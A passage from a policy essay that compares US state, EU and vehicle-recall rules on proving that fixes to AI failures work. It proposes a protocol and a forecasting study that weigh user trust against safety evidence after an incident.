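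Two other provisions come closer to requiring evidence. Large developers in both states must publish a framework that describes how they respond to critical safety incidents and how they use outsiders to assess whether their safeguards against catastrophic risk work. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first failure to follow its own framework. A developer that promised to repeat the failed test after every fix would have to do so, but developers can avoid this duty by promising something vaguer. Both laws also prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The states could therefore punish a company that lied about fixing such a risk, but not one that reasonably believed an ineffective fix had worked.

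Illinois will require annual audits from 1 January 2028. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors must have no financial conflicts and will assess whether the developer substantially complies with the law and how well its internal controls work. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report. Such an audit could show that a company followed its procedure after an incident, but the procedure might be inadequate.

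The EU's rule comes closest to what an assessor needs. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a company that reports a serious incident must investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This helps preserve the evidence for a before-and-after test. But the article doesn't set a standard for showing that the corrective action worked.

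Article 73 covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as some medical and hiring software. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to as late as December 2027 for most such uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay.

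The federal crash order produces far more public data than the state laws, but it doesn't require companies to report mileage, as IIHS complained. A recall adds a description of the defect and the remedy. Manufacturers must then report how many vehicles have received the remedy, but that count doesn't show whether the remedy works. The regulator can investigate whether a remedy is adequate, as it did with Tesla, but companies don't have to prove that a remedy is adequate before they close a recall.

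None of these rules routinely requires a company to prove that its fix worked, partly because nobody can measure a recurrence rate within 72 hours. A regulator could solve this by requiring a second report, for example after 90 days. It would give the cause, the results of running the test that reproduces the failure on the versions before and after the fix, the number of repeat failures, and the exposure.

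### A protocol for recording trust and safety together

An assessor who has this evidence can use trust without treating it as a substitute for safety. The protocol proposed below uses the pharmacy as its example, but the same steps would suit a driverless taxi.

1. Within a week of the incident, define a repeat failure and decide how much exposure to count.
2. Survey the same customers, former customers and pharmacists now and again after three months. Ask about the chatbot's skill at the task that went wrong, the company's honesty, and how often people think dangerous answers occur.
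3. Keep a dated list of apologies, announcements, advertising and major news stories.
4. Have a separate team collect the evidence about the fix and reach a conclusion before it sees the survey results.
5. Compare the two, and open an inquiry if they disagree.

The fourth step prevents a reassuring poll from influencing how the team reads a doubtful test. The table shows what the assessor would do with the results.

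| | Evidence shows that the fix worked | Evidence is poor or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Trust recovers | Keep counting repeat failures | Open an inquiry into why trust rose; warn users and keep restrictions |
| Trust stays low | Open an inquiry into what people object to and what the tests may have missed | Keep restrictions and require a better fix |

The assessor must decide beforehand how large a gap triggers an inquiry. If customers think that 1 answer in 10,000 is dangerous and pharmacists find 1 in 1,000, the tenfold gap is clearly worth investigating. A gap of 20% could easily come from the survey's wording. A threefold gap might be a reasonable starting point, but no research supports a particular figure.

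A fixed trust target wouldn't serve the same purpose, because a score that would be too high for chatbot B could be too low for chatbot A. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) propose ranges for interpreting scores on a trust questionnaire, and usefully warn that complete trust may be a sign of overtrust. But they based the ranges on how 938 people described their own trust after watching short videos about facial recognition, and didn't compare the scores with how well the technology worked.

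Low trust after a successful fix isn't necessarily a problem either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people who made more use of the evidence behind an AI's advice tended to say they relied on the AI less. If the pharmacy's customers have started to check the chatbot's answers against the leaflet in the box, lower trust may accompany safer behaviour. The inquiry should find out whether customers are doing this before the company tries to regain their trust.

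Under this protocol, a rise in trust can never end an inquiry or relax a safety requirement. This removes most of the incentive to inflate the trust figure, which would otherwise be a serious problem (Goodhart's law). A company with good test results and a hidden fault could still avoid an inquiry by persuading people to trust it, but random inspections would reduce that risk.

### A study to test the protocol

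A study could use assessors' forecasts to test the protocol's assumption that trust adds information to the safety evidence. Researchers would collect several hundred cases in which an AI system failed and the company announced a fix. Most of the failures would have to be minor, such as a customer-service chatbot quoting the wrong refund policy, because serious incidents are rare. For each case, the researchers would prepare one file of evidence about the fix and another of trust survey results.

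They would then randomly assign assessors to see the evidence about the fix, the trust surveys or both. Each assessor would estimate the probability that the same failure would happen again within an agreed amount of exposure. Independent testers, who hadn't seen the forecasts, would then check whether it did. The researchers could score each forecast with

error = (forecast probability − outcome)²

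where the outcome is 1 if the failure happens again and 0 if it doesn't. An assessor who gave a 20% chance to a failure that recurred would have an error of 0.64, while one who gave it 70% would have an error of 0.09. If assessors with both files had clearly lower errors than those with only the evidence about the fix, trust would have added useful information. If their errors were higher, the surveys would have misled them.

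A second part of the study would test whether a gap between trust and the safety evidence is a useful trigger for an inquiry. Researchers would open an inquiry in every case with a gap and in a random sample of the other cases. Without that sample, they couldn't tell whether the gap had helped them find faults. If inquiries found an undiscovered fault in 30% of cases with a gap and 10% of the others, about 60 inquiries in each group would give the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

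Companies with weak fixes would have the most reason not to take part, and their absence could make trust look like a better guide to safety than it is. An insurer could reduce this problem by making participation a condition of cover, or a regulator could require every company that reports an incident to take part.
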